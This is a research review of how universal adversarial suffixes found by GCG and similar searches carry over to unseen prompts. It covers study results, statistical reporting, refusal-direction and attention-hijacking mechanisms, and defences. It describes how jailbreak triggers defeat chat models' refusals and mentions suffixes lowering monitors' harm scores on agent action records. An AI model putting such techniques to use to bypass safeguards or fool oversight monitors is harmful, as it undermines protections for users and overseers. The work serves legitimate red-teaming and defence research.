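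More prompts would barely reduce this uncertainty. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3 runs and 100 prompts, the standard error of the average success rate is at most about 13 points, and using 1,000 prompts reduces it only to about 12. Using 12 runs with 100 prompts reduces it to about 8. Estimating the average to within 10 points takes about 18 runs.

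Whether a test needs several runs depends on the claim. One run is enough to show that a particular string works on a large share of prompts, if it passes a proper held-out test, and one such string may be all an attacker needs. It takes several runs to show that the search method reliably finds such strings, or that one model resists attack better than another.

*FlipJev* reports a pooled success rate of 43%, with an interval of 37% to 49% that treats the 264 documents as independent. But the nine triggers, one per dataset, had success rates from 10% to 67%. Treating the nine datasets as the units gives an interval of about 27% to 60%. The narrower interval is suitable for these nine triggers on documents like those tested, while the wider one is a better guide to what a new trigger search would achieve on a new dataset.

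A mixed-effects model can separate these sources of variation. In its simplest form, the probability p of success for prompt i with trigger j is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β + aᵢ + bⱼ

Here β is the overall level, aᵢ is the prompt's vulnerability and bⱼ is the trigger's strength. The model estimates how much prompts and triggers vary instead of treating every reply as unrelated. If several triggers share a run or a source prompt, the tester adds a term for that too. Ball and colleagues ran GCG with 100 random seeds for each of 100 source prompts. Their model has terms for the target prompt, the source prompt and the individual suffix, so it doesn't treat the 990,000 results as independent observations. A property of the target prompt still has only 100 different values in those data, however many suffixes the researchers try.

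Resampling is a simpler alternative:

1. Draw search runs at random with replacement, as many as there were originally, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw held-out prompts in the same way, keeping near-duplicates together.
3. Calculate the average success rate for the chosen runs and prompts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

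Neither method can make up for too few runs. Resampling three runs can produce only ten different combinations, and a mixed-effects model can't estimate the variation between runs well from so few. It is better to show each run's result separately. Results from a single seed also call for caution. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports that German replies rose from 53% to 70% of 30 prompts when the search ran at a higher numerical precision, but notes that this difference is within the variation between seeds.

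### The minimum a report should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a held-out success rate:

- the population of prompts, and the number of search, validation and held-out prompts
- the exact model, chat template, system prompt, temperature and maximum reply length
- the number of successes and prompts for the trigger and for each control, with any negative lift left negative
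- the judge and its criteria, with its precision and recall on a human-labelled sample from the same test
- the number of search runs, the result of each, and how the tester chose the final trigger
- the number of triggers and replies tried per prompt, and the rule for counting a success
- a 95% interval, and whether it allows for variation between prompts, between runs or both

A few sentences can report most of the results, as in this invented example: "We ran ten searches on the same 25 prompts and chose one trigger using 50 validation prompts. It succeeded on 61 of 125 held-out prompts (49%; 95% interval for the sampling of prompts, 40% to 57%), with one reply per prompt. The model complied with 4 of the 125 without the trigger, 5 with a random string of equal length and 9 with a plain request. The final triggers from all ten searches averaged 24% on the same held-out prompts and ranged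 from 3% to 52%." The best of the ten triggers scored 52%, slightly more than the chosen one, but the tester chose before seeing the held-out results, so the headline figure remains 49%.

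## What tests on unseen prompts have found

A trigger that works on the prompts it was optimised on usually also works on similar new prompts on the same model. Published success rates on held-out prompts range from about 2% to 98%. Much of this range comes from how well each search succeeded, and the rest comes from differences between models, prompts, judges and ways of choosing the trigger.

### Early results for chat models

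In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised one GCG suffix for each of two open chat models on 25 AdvBench instructions, then tested it on 100 others. They did the same with AutoPrompt. Meade and colleagues later repeated a similar test of BEAST, which builds a trigger one token at a time from the model's own predictions, without gradients. The table shows their average over three triggers per model, alongside the figures from BEAST's original paper.

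| Search method | Model | Search prompts | Held-out prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna-7B | 100% | 98% | 2 |
| GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88% | 84% | 4 |
| AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B | 96% | 98% | −2 |
| AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 36% | 35% | 1 |
| BEAST, original | Vicuna-7B | 95.0% | 84.4% | 10.6 |
| BEAST, original | Vicuna-13B | 80.0% | 68.1% | 11.9 |
| BEAST, repeated | Vicuna-7B | 33.3% | 35.8% | −2.5 |
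| BEAST, repeated | Vicuna-13B | 16.7% | 11.7% | 5.0 |

The held-out success rates range from 12% to 98%, but none differs from the rate on the search prompts by more than 12 points. A low held-out rate in this table mostly reflects a trigger that also did poorly on its search prompts. When Meade and colleagues repeated BEAST on Vicuna-7B, for example, success fell by 62 points on the search prompts and 49 points on the held-out ones. Their searches had trouble finding a strong trigger, but the weaker triggers they found worked about as well on held-out prompts as on search prompts.

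The original BEAST triggers show the clearest sign of overfitting, with gaps of 11 and 12 points. The repeated test can neither confirm nor rule out that gaps of this size are typical, because the results for its three Vicuna-7B triggers varied so much (a standard deviation of about 24 points on held-out prompts).

Vicuna-7B is also too easy a target to show much about GCG in particular, since AutoPrompt reached 98% there as well. The two methods' results differ far more on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG's 84% on that model was the first strong evidence that one string could defeat a firmly aligned chat model's refusals across many new requests, although it came from one search and one collection of requests.

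### New instructions from other collections

Meade and colleagues used a wider range of new prompts. For each of 13 models, they optimised three triggers on the same 25 AdvBench instructions. They measured the average lift on those instructions, on 25 unseen ones from AdvBench, and on four other collections. The last column shows the results for four models aligned by fine-tuning on example conversations.

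| Collection | Instructions | Subject | Lift on the four fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, unseen | 25 | Mixed harmful requests | Higher than on the search prompts, for all four |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | Ten malicious aims, such as theft and tax fraud | Substantial |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Disputed topics, such as immigration | Substantial |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Hate speech | Substantial |
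| Q-Harm | 100 | Requests from an Anthropic dataset used to train assistants | Much lower, but still present |

The triggers worked on hate speech and controversial topics even though the search prompts covered neither, so they probably did not depend on the subjects of those prompts. This is a stronger test than one on AdvBench alone, where an unseen instruction may rephrase one used in the search.

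All four models showed a higher lift on the unseen AdvBench prompts, which is surprising because overfitting would produce the opposite. However, all four searches used the same 25 prompts, and all four tests used the same other 25. If the unseen half happened to contain easier requests, every model would tend to show a higher lift there. Swapping the two halves and repeating the searches would show whether this was the reason. The result is good evidence against a large generalisation gap, but weak evidence that triggers work better on new prompts.

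A high baseline doesn't explain the low lift on Q-Harm. In their preprint, Meade and colleagues report that, with no trigger added, seven models each responded harmfully to at most 9% of Q-Harm requests, which leaves room for a lift of at least 91 points. The requests may differ in wording, or it may be harder for a trigger to make models comply with them, and the published comparison can't separate these possibilities.

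Different baselines also make lifts hard to compare between collections. Without a trigger, Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies to 35% of MaliciousInstruct prompts and 9% of Q-Harm prompts. If a trigger had a lift of 45 points on both and never turned a harmful reply into a refusal, it would have overcome 69% of the refusals on MaliciousInstruct (45/65) but only 49% on Q-Harm (45/91). Reporting the share of refusals overcome alongside the lift would make results easier to compare.

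Llama-Guard, the classifier that judged the replies, processed at most 64 tokens of each, so a reply that began harmfully and turned into a refusal after that point would still count as a success. Meade and colleagues labelled 256 replies themselves, and their labels agreed with the classifier's at 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not check whether the replies were useful, so the results are better evidence that triggers produce unsafe text on new prompts than that they produce useful answers.

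The instructions in all five collections are similar in length, and many are similar in style, so the results can't support a claim about all forms of request.

Triggers were much less successful against most models aligned by preference optimisation, so there was less success to carry over to unseen prompts. After 100 search steps, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β still showed no lift in attack success, whereas the fine-tuned models had reached a lift of at least 40 points. As an exception, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model by each method on the same dataset, and the preference-trained version was about as easy to attack as the fine-tuned one. They suspect that it was too small, or had too little training data, to gain the usual resistance.

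### Triggers found on one prompt

A search on 25 prompts is meant to find a string that works on all of them, but any generality in a string optimised on one prompt is accidental. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each optimised on a single instruction. Most worked on more than 2% of the 741 test instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The test instructions were the 520 in AdvBench and 221 from StrongREJECT, a collection of more challenging requests.

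The 1,200 suffixes come from only 300 searches, because the researchers saved many of them partway through a run. Suffixes saved early may be weaker than the final ones, so the distribution may differ from what 1,200 completed searches would produce.

The 2% threshold is also low. It corresponds to 15 instructions, and AdvBench contains many versions of the same request. Each behaviour has nine phrasings on average, so a suffix that worked only on the behaviour it was optimised on could score 1.2%. One that worked only on the 25 instructions containing the same word for a weapon could score 3.4%. Suffixes just above 2% may therefore not generalise. The stronger ones clearly do, because a suffix that works on 20% of the collection succeeds on 148 instructions, far too many for this repetition to explain.

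Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier to grade how harmful and useful each reply was from 0 to 1, and counted only grades of 0.65 or more as successes. This makes these results more convincing, because a reply that merely avoided refusal phrases would not have counted.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. They found that triggers are "inherently prompt-universal", even when the search uses one request and one model. Researchers had generally believed that an optimised trigger was specific to the prompt used to find it, unless the search included several prompts.

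A search on one prompt can produce a trigger that works on many others, but a typical result may work on very few. In a separate experiment on three models, Ben-Tov and colleagues' single-instruction suffixes worked on an average of 35% of instructions for one model but 2% for another. Success rates in Wertheizer and colleagues' tests on new prompts also varied by target model, from under 1% to about half.

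### Is a search on many prompts necessary?

If optimising on one prompt can be enough to produce a broad trigger, adding more prompts may only improve the odds of finding one. Ben-Tov and colleagues came closest to testing this with equal computation. They compared ten single-instruction suffixes with one joint suffix, and repeated the comparison three times for each model.

| Model | Average success of single-instruction suffixes | Repetitions in which at least one beat the joint suffix |
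|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 0 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 2 of 3 |

Choosing well among separate searches could have replaced the joint search on Qwen, but not on Gemma.

Separate and joint searches both did badly on Llama. The single-instruction suffixes worked on only about 2% of the instructions on average, yet more than a third of them beat the joint suffix. The joint suffix must therefore have worked on fewer than 10% of the instructions in at least one repetition. Searching on ten prompts did not reliably overcome this model's resistance.

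Optimising a suffix on several prompts may help even when the attacker has only one request. Zou and colleagues ran a separate GCG search for each of 100 instructions and tested each suffix on its own instruction. These suffixes worked for 99% of the instructions on Vicuna-7B but only 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The joint suffix for Llama-2, optimised on 25 prompts, worked on 84% of held-out instructions. An attacker who wanted an answer to one of those held-out requests would probably have done better with the joint suffix than with a new search.

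A joint search also takes much more computation, and it did not always do better than separate searches. With AutoPrompt on the same model, separate searches succeeded 45% of the time, while the joint trigger succeeded on 35% of unseen prompts. GCG's 84% success rate on unseen prompts may reflect an unusually good run. When Meade and colleagues tried to reproduce it, their three joint triggers averaged 38% on unseen prompts, below the 56% for separate searches.

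A trigger can work on many prompts without being optimised on many, but optimising on many prompts can make such a trigger much easier to find on some models. Estimating this advantage directly would require running each approach many times with the same amount of computation.

### Classifiers and question answering

Tests on unseen inputs predate chat models. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one part of each dataset and tested them on another. Their tasks included sentiment analysis, in which a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The table gives accuracy on the test data. For inference, the last column covers five one-word triggers per class, tested on one of the two models used in the search.

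| Task and correct label | Trigger length | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: positive | 3 words | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Sentiment: negative | 3 words | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Inference: entailment | 1 word | 89.5% | 0.03% to 1.5% |
| Inference: neutral | 1 word | 84.6% | 0.5% to 6.1% |
| Inference: contradiction | 1 word | 86.3% | 73.3% to 80.4% |

Adding a single word made the model misclassify almost every entailment example but barely affected contradiction examples, even though the model, dataset and search method were the same. An average over the three classes would hide this difference and would change with the mix of classes in the test set.

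In sentiment analysis, longer triggers reduced accuracy on new positive reviews more, to 13% with ten words compared with 46% with one. In the test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct described in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, however, longer suffixes did worse on held-out prompts. More tokens give a search more ways to influence the model but also more room to overfit, so there is no reason to expect length to have the same effect everywhere.

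Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions by selecting words from a paragraph. They placed a trigger containing a false answer at the start of the paragraph and counted the attack as successful only if the model returned exactly that answer. They searched for triggers using 2,000 examples and tested them on a separate set of 2,455 questions.

| Type of question | Held-out questions | Success rate |
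|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 46.7% |

Weighted by the number of questions, the triggers' success rate on new questions is 46%. Adding the false answer alone worked much less often, so the other words in the trigger mattered. Those words also worked with other false answers of the same type. When the researchers substituted one without a new search, the success rates were between 41% and 49%. Moving the trigger for "why" questions to the end of the paragraph raised its success rate from 31.6% to 37.4%.

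The paper's abstract gives a figure of 72% for "why" questions, but this comes from a different model, which the researchers queried repeatedly to shorten the trigger until it worked better there. For the model used in the search, the success rate on unseen questions was 31.6%.

More recent work has tested suffixes on language models that classify text by choosing between possible labels. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, searched for suffixes using training data from five tasks together and tested them on separate validation data. A single suffix of four to ten tokens consistently reduced accuracy. This shows that a suffix can work on new examples from the tasks it was optimised on, but the experiment did not test it on a new task.

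Some of the models also had low accuracy to begin with, so it had little room to fall. On a physical reasoning task with two possible answers, Phi-1.5 was right only 48% of the time without a suffix or any worked examples. A small drop there could mean that the suffix is weak or that the model was already performing at about chance.

### Automated decisions about documents

*FlipJev* (October 2026) tested suffixes on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer to a developer's question. The attacker could add text to the document but not change the question. The search repeatedly edited a few words of a suffix and kept the versions that most increased the average probability of the wrong answer on ten documents.

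For each of nine datasets, the researchers randomly chose ten search documents and up to 30 held-out ones. Jev had correctly answered "yes" to a question about each document, with a probability of at least 80%. The suffix could not contain words that named the subject of the question, so adding it did not change the correct answer. For comparison, they ran a separate search for each of 20 other documents per dataset.

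| Dataset | Average document length (tokens) | Search reached its target | Held-out decisions reversed by one suffix | Decisions reversed by separate searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent abstracts | 109 | Yes | 20 of 30 (67%) | 30% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 66 | Yes | 19 of 30 (63%) | 5% |
| Short questions | 15 | Yes | 17 of 30 (57%) | 65% |
| Court decisions | 2,163 | Yes | 17 of 30 (57%) | 15% |
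| Full scientific papers | 2,831 | Yes | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5% |
| Online forum posts | 283 | Yes | 10 of 24 (42%) | 55% |
| Community questions and answers | 86 | Yes | 10 of 30 (33%) | 45% |
| News | 50 | No | 3 of 30 (10%) | 30% |
| Scientific abstracts | 261 | No | 3 of 30 (10%) | 40% |

In total, the suffixes reversed 114 of 264 decisions (43%), while a neutral note reversed none. Whether the search reached its target (third column) explains much of the variation. The target was an average probability above 50% for the wrong answer on the ten search documents. The seven suffixes that reached it reversed 108 of 204 held-out decisions (53%), and the two that did not reversed 6 of 60 (10%). The low rates for news and scientific abstracts therefore look like failures of the search, and are weak evidence of how well a successful suffix would generalise.

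The successful searches also stopped soon after reaching the target, so longer searches might have produced stronger suffixes. The target was an average probability, so it doesn't show the share of search documents on which the suffix reversed the decision. Without that share, readers can't calculate the generalisation gap.

A universal suffix did better than separate searches for each document on four of the nine datasets, and overall (43% compared with 32%). As with Zou and colleagues' suffix for Llama-2, optimising for several inputs could work better on a new input than optimising for that input directly. However, the search for a universal suffix had a much larger budget. It could try 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, or about 50,000 queries. Each separate search could use 2,000 queries, and its success rate was still rising when they ran out.

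#### New questions on the same model

The researchers then applied each suffix to the other eight datasets, which all had different questions. The suffix found on full scientific papers reversed 90% to 100% of the decisions in five of them, with 20 documents per dataset, but had reversed only 50% in its own dataset. A held-out test on similar documents can therefore greatly underestimate how well a trigger works elsewhere.

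The scientific-paper suffix was the best of nine, and the others were much less general. The average success rate across all 72 combinations of a suffix and another dataset was 18%. The scientific-paper suffix accounted for more than a third of the combined success rates, and the other eight averaged at most about 13%. The experiment shows that a suffix can work on very different questions on this model, but a new search is unlikely to produce one that does.

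#### Long and short documents

These results also bear on Meade and colleagues' concern that triggers may work less well on longer instructions. The scientific-paper suffix did best on five datasets whose texts all average under 300 tokens. It reversed only 45% of the much longer court decisions, close to its 50% on scientific papers. Long documents may dilute the effect of a short suffix. But the suffix did less well on two other datasets with short texts, so length can't be the whole explanation.

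In a smaller experiment on emails, by contrast, triggers worked better on long inputs than on short ones. Researchers tested six suffixes, each found on a single long email, on 49 other emails. Each suffix reversed between 12 and 21 of the 49 decisions, or 33% on average, which is further evidence that a search on one input can produce a fairly general trigger. The suffixes worked on 74% of long, natural emails but only 12% of short, easy ones. They may have fitted the form of long emails, or the decisions on short emails may have been harder to reverse. Neither experiment supports a general rule that triggers work better on short or long inputs.

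### Why the results differ

A low success rate in one study can be consistent with a high one in another, because the test conditions may differ. Several comparisons keep most conditions the same and show how much a single factor can change the success rate.

| Factor | Comparison | Success on prompts outside the search |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Ben-Tov and colleagues' single-instruction suffixes on three models, with the same search method and judge | Averages of 2%, 11% and 35% |
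| Prompt set | One *FlipJev* suffix on different datasets | 45% of court decisions, at least 90% in five other datasets |
| Judge | The same replies from Gemma-2-2B, scored in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* | 64% by a phrase list, 32% by the HarmBench judge |
| Search run | Meade and colleagues' three triggers for Llama2-7B-Chat | Average 38%, standard deviation 20 points |

Any of these four factors could turn an impressive result into a modest one. Zou and colleagues' 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Ben-Tov and colleagues' average of 11% on Gemma2-2B differ in all four, as well as in the number of search prompts, so the gap between them can't measure the benefit of searching on more prompts.

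Whether a search finds a trigger that works probably depends most on the model. Meade and colleagues found that triggers produced high lift on new prompts for fine-tuned models, but little lift for most preference-trained models, even on the prompts used in the search.

The choice of prompts affects the measured success rate even when the triggers are equally strong. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' collection, a suffix that worked on 80% of the AdvBench requests and none of the harder StrongREJECT requests would have an overall success rate of 56%.

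The studies also used different standards for success. Zou and colleagues looked for refusal phrases, while Ben-Tov and colleagues required a high grade for harmful content. The cut-off matters even for automated decisions, which seem simpler to judge because the answer either changes or does not. In one *FlipJev* test on records of AI agents' actions, a suffix lowered the harm score of all 30 held-out records but changed the verdict on only one, a success rate of 3%.

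The remaining comparisons are difficult because results depend on which trigger is tested. Zou and colleagues' 84% is for one suffix from one search, whereas Meade and colleagues' 38% is an average over three searches. Results varied so much across those three that another search could plausibly reach 84%, so the two figures do not conflict.

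## Why some triggers carry over to new prompts

A trigger optimised on a few requests can work on many unrelated ones only if it changes something the model does with all of them. One early explanation was that triggers are close in meaning to the text they produce. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) studied triggers that made GPT-2 write racist or conspiratorial text. They found that the model represented these triggers as more similar to the kind of text the search had aimed for than to most other text. This may explain triggers that always produce the same kind of text. It is less useful for explaining suffixes that defeat refusals, because one string can hardly be close in meaning to answers about fraud, weapons and hate speech all at once. For chat models, researchers have instead studied the internal signal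 that leads to a refusal.

### The refusal direction

As a model reads, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the token's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. The refusal direction v is the difference between the two averages:

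v = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Each layer and token position gives a different v, so they kept the one that best controlled refusals on separate validation prompts. They then changed the activations directly. To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it, where u is v scaled to a length of 1:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

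Removing the direction made 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. This is causal evidence that refusal depends on the direction. The direction is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent a concept such as harm or danger.

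Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining an incomplete request. On Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of them was only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular), but adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way. The choice of prompts therefore changes the measured direction much more than it changes the direction's effect on behaviour.

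### Push and sideways shift

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to describe what happens when a suffix meets a prompt. Let a be the activation at the end of the instruction without the suffix, and a′ the activation with it. They defined three quantities:

refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

orthogonal shift = ‖(a′ − p(a′)) − (a − p(a))‖, where p(x) = (x · v / ‖v‖²)v

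Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the prompt activates refusal on its own. Push is how much the suffix lowers that activation. The function p gives the part of an activation that lies along v. The orthogonal shift is the length of the change the suffix makes to the activation, after removing the part of that change along v.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Prompt A has the activation (6, 2) and prompt B has (4, 2), so the harmful average is (5, 2). If the harmless average is (1, 2), the refusal direction is (4, 0). Its length only changes the units, so the table uses (1, 0), which makes refusal activation equal to the first number. In this example, the model refuses whenever that number is above 2.

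| Prompt and suffix | Without suffix | With suffix | Refusal connectivity | Push | Orthogonal shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with suffix X | (6, 2) | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 1 | Refuses |
| B with suffix X | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | 4 | 3 | 1 | Complies |
| A with suffix Y | (6, 2) | (5, 6) | 6 | 1 | 4 | Refuses |
| B with suffix Y | (4, 2) | (3, 6) | 4 | 1 | 4 | Refuses |

Suffix X pushes both prompts equally far but works only on B, which started closer to the threshold. If the search had run on prompt A, it would have produced a suffix that fails on the prompt it was optimised on but works on another. Ball and colleagues found real suffixes like this, and differences in refusal connectivity are one possible reason. In a real model, a suffix's push also varies between prompts, and there is no sharp threshold.

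### Which quantities predict success

Ball and colleagues used their mixed-effects models to relate these quantities to whether a suffix succeeded on a new prompt. For each of four language models, they used 100 prompts with 100 suffixes optimised on each, which gave 990,000 pairs of a suffix and a new prompt. The table gives the coefficient for each quantity when it is the only predictor and when all three are included together. With a coefficient of β, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^β. Coefficients marked "n.s." are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

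| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Refusal connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
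| Variation explained by all three | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Push is the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna. On Qwen, its coefficient is 3.05, so a one-unit increase in push multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase would raise a 1% chance to only about 3%.

Refusal connectivity matters for three of the models when the analysis also includes push, but only for Vicuna when connectivity is the only predictor. This may be because the refusal activation that remains after adding a suffix equals connectivity minus push. A prompt with high connectivity leaves more room for a large push, so the two effects can cancel out when the analysis omits push. For a given push, higher connectivity leaves more refusal activation, so the model is more likely to refuse.

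Vicuna's large coefficient may come partly from prompts with low connectivity that never needed a trigger. The 990,000 pairs cover all 100 prompts, including some that Vicuna answers without any suffix.

When push and connectivity are held constant, the orthogonal shift helps transfer on two models and hurts it on the other two. On Qwen, its effect also depends heavily on push, since the coefficient for their interaction (−0.91) is three times as large as the one for orthogonal shift itself.

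Similarity in meaning between the original prompt and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success on its own. Adding it to these three quantities changed the share of variation explained by less than 2 percentage points on every model. When similarity was measured with a separate sentence-comparison model instead of the target model's own activations, it explained at most 0.6% on its own. A distant topic therefore doesn't necessarily make a held-out prompt harder to attack.

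These are correlations, and push is measured on the same pair whose outcome it predicts. A low refusal activation just before the reply is close to being the decision to comply, so its correlation with compliance is not very surprising. The result shows where in the model successful suffixes differ from unsuccessful ones, but not why some suffixes have a larger push than others.

Ball and colleagues also had Vicuna rephrase each prompt ten times. Versions with higher refusal connectivity were only slightly harder to attack, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Some rephrasings turned the request into a hypothetical question, which could affect the reply in other ways.

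### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied an earlier step, the flow of information from the suffix to the tokens just before the reply. A token receives information from earlier tokens through attention, which weights each earlier token's contribution and sums the results. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The last tokens before the reply belong to the chat template and are the same for every prompt, so any information they carry about the request must come through attention.

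To find out which connections matter, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma2-2B and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. The attacks almost always failed when the researchers blocked attention to the template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked attention to the reply itself. To test whether the suffix merely supplies the first agreeing word, they wrote the affirmative opening into the reply in advance and blocked attention to the template tokens again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, which suggests that the suffix does more than supply that word.

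A second test worked in the opposite direction, using 300 pairs of one failed and one successful attack on the same instruction. In most pairs, copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made the failed attack succeed. Together, the two tests are strong causal evidence that a GCG suffix acts mainly through the attention output at these few tokens.

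They next measured how much of that intake comes from the suffix. Let Y be the total attention output at the last template token in one layer, and Y_T the part contributed by a group of tokens T. The dominance score of T is:

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1), the instruction (0, −1) and the rest of the input (1, 0), the total is (4, 0). The suffix then has a score of 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest of the input has 0.25. The instruction has a score of 0 because its contribution, though not zero, is perpendicular to the total.

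Ben-Tov and colleagues call it "hijacking" when one group of tokens scores much higher than the others. On 30 harmful instructions, GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other added text of similar length, including random words, formatting requests and hand-written commands to comply. In successful attacks, the instruction's score fell sharply. In one example traced layer by layer, the instruction's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15.

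The 1,200 suffixes varied widely in universality, which let the researchers test whether suffixes that hijacked the model more strongly were also more universal. For 350 of them, they averaged the dominance score over a set of instructions and compared it with the share of all 741 instructions on which the suffix worked. In layer 20 of Gemma2, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62), but the first and last layers showed no such relationship. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, the highest correlation in any layer was 0.62 (0.46 to 0.74).

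The pattern also appeared when they measured dominance only on pairs where the model refused, so hijacking is not just a by-product of compliance. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, and other differences between suffixes may explain much of the rest. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the pool includes suffixes saved at different steps of the same search.

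#### Weakening the strongest connections

If hijacking causes the attacks to succeed, reducing it should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's message to the template tokens and cut each to a tenth of its strength. This requires no training and no knowledge of which tokens belong to a suffix. They tested it on 1,500 attack prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the change. The table also shows the drop in score, in percentage points, on two tests of usefulness. AlpacaEval compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

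| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on AlpacaEval | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The defence cut attack success by more than half on every model, with little downside. However, the suffixes came from searches on unprotected models, and an attacker who knew about the defence could run a new search on protected ones.

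*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different defence, which trains Llama-3-8B to refuse through several directions so that suppressing one is not enough to stop it refusing. GCG reduced the activation of five of these directions by only 10% to 15% each. AutoDAN and PAIR, two other automated attacks, reduced the activation of the first two by 53% to 58% but the other three by less.

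### One process or two?

Push describes the refusal signal just before the reply, and hijacking describes how information reaches that point. The two could easily be stages of one process, in which the suffix takes over the attention of the last tokens, so less of the harmful request reaches them and refusal activation stays low.

Arditi and colleagues observed both stages together, though only for one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. On 128 harmful instructions, the suffix lowered refusal activation to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the suffix in place, the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction contributed much less to it, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix.

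In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) identified attention heads whose contribution to refusal drops under successful attacks, then suppressed them on harmful requests with no attack added. Suppressing eight heads raised the success rate of these requests from about zero to 95% on Llama-3-8B and 82% on Llama-2-7B. Suppressing about 20 randomly chosen heads gave only 4% and 10%. Losing a few specific heads is therefore enough to prevent most refusals, although this does not prove that GCG suffixes work only this way.

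In the same experiments, other heads, mostly in later layers, responded even more strongly under attack than to the plain harmful request. The model therefore still carried signs of harmful content while it complied, which complicates the idea that it simply stops registering the request. The attack's tokens drew attention away from the request and also contributed negatively to refusal in the suppressed heads. These results pool GCG with several other attacks and come from only 176 successful attacks on one model and 378 on the other, so they may not describe a typical GCG suffix.

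Triggers placed at the start of the message pose another problem for the attention account. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to optimise such triggers on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The triggers succeeded on 35% of the prompts they were optimised on, close to the 40% for suffixes. But in the successful attacks, attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the reply, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to the template tokens before it, so the findings do not directly conflict. Still, a trigger may be able to overcome refusal without the attention pattern seen with suffixes.

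Other jailbreaks lower the same kind of signal in different ways. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered perceived harmfulness, measured at the end of the instruction, in most of the models it covers. *HARC* (2026), which did not test GCG, treats harmfulness and refusal as separate signals. It found that a well-known role-play prompt suppressed only refusal, while an attack that disguises requests as code suppressed both.

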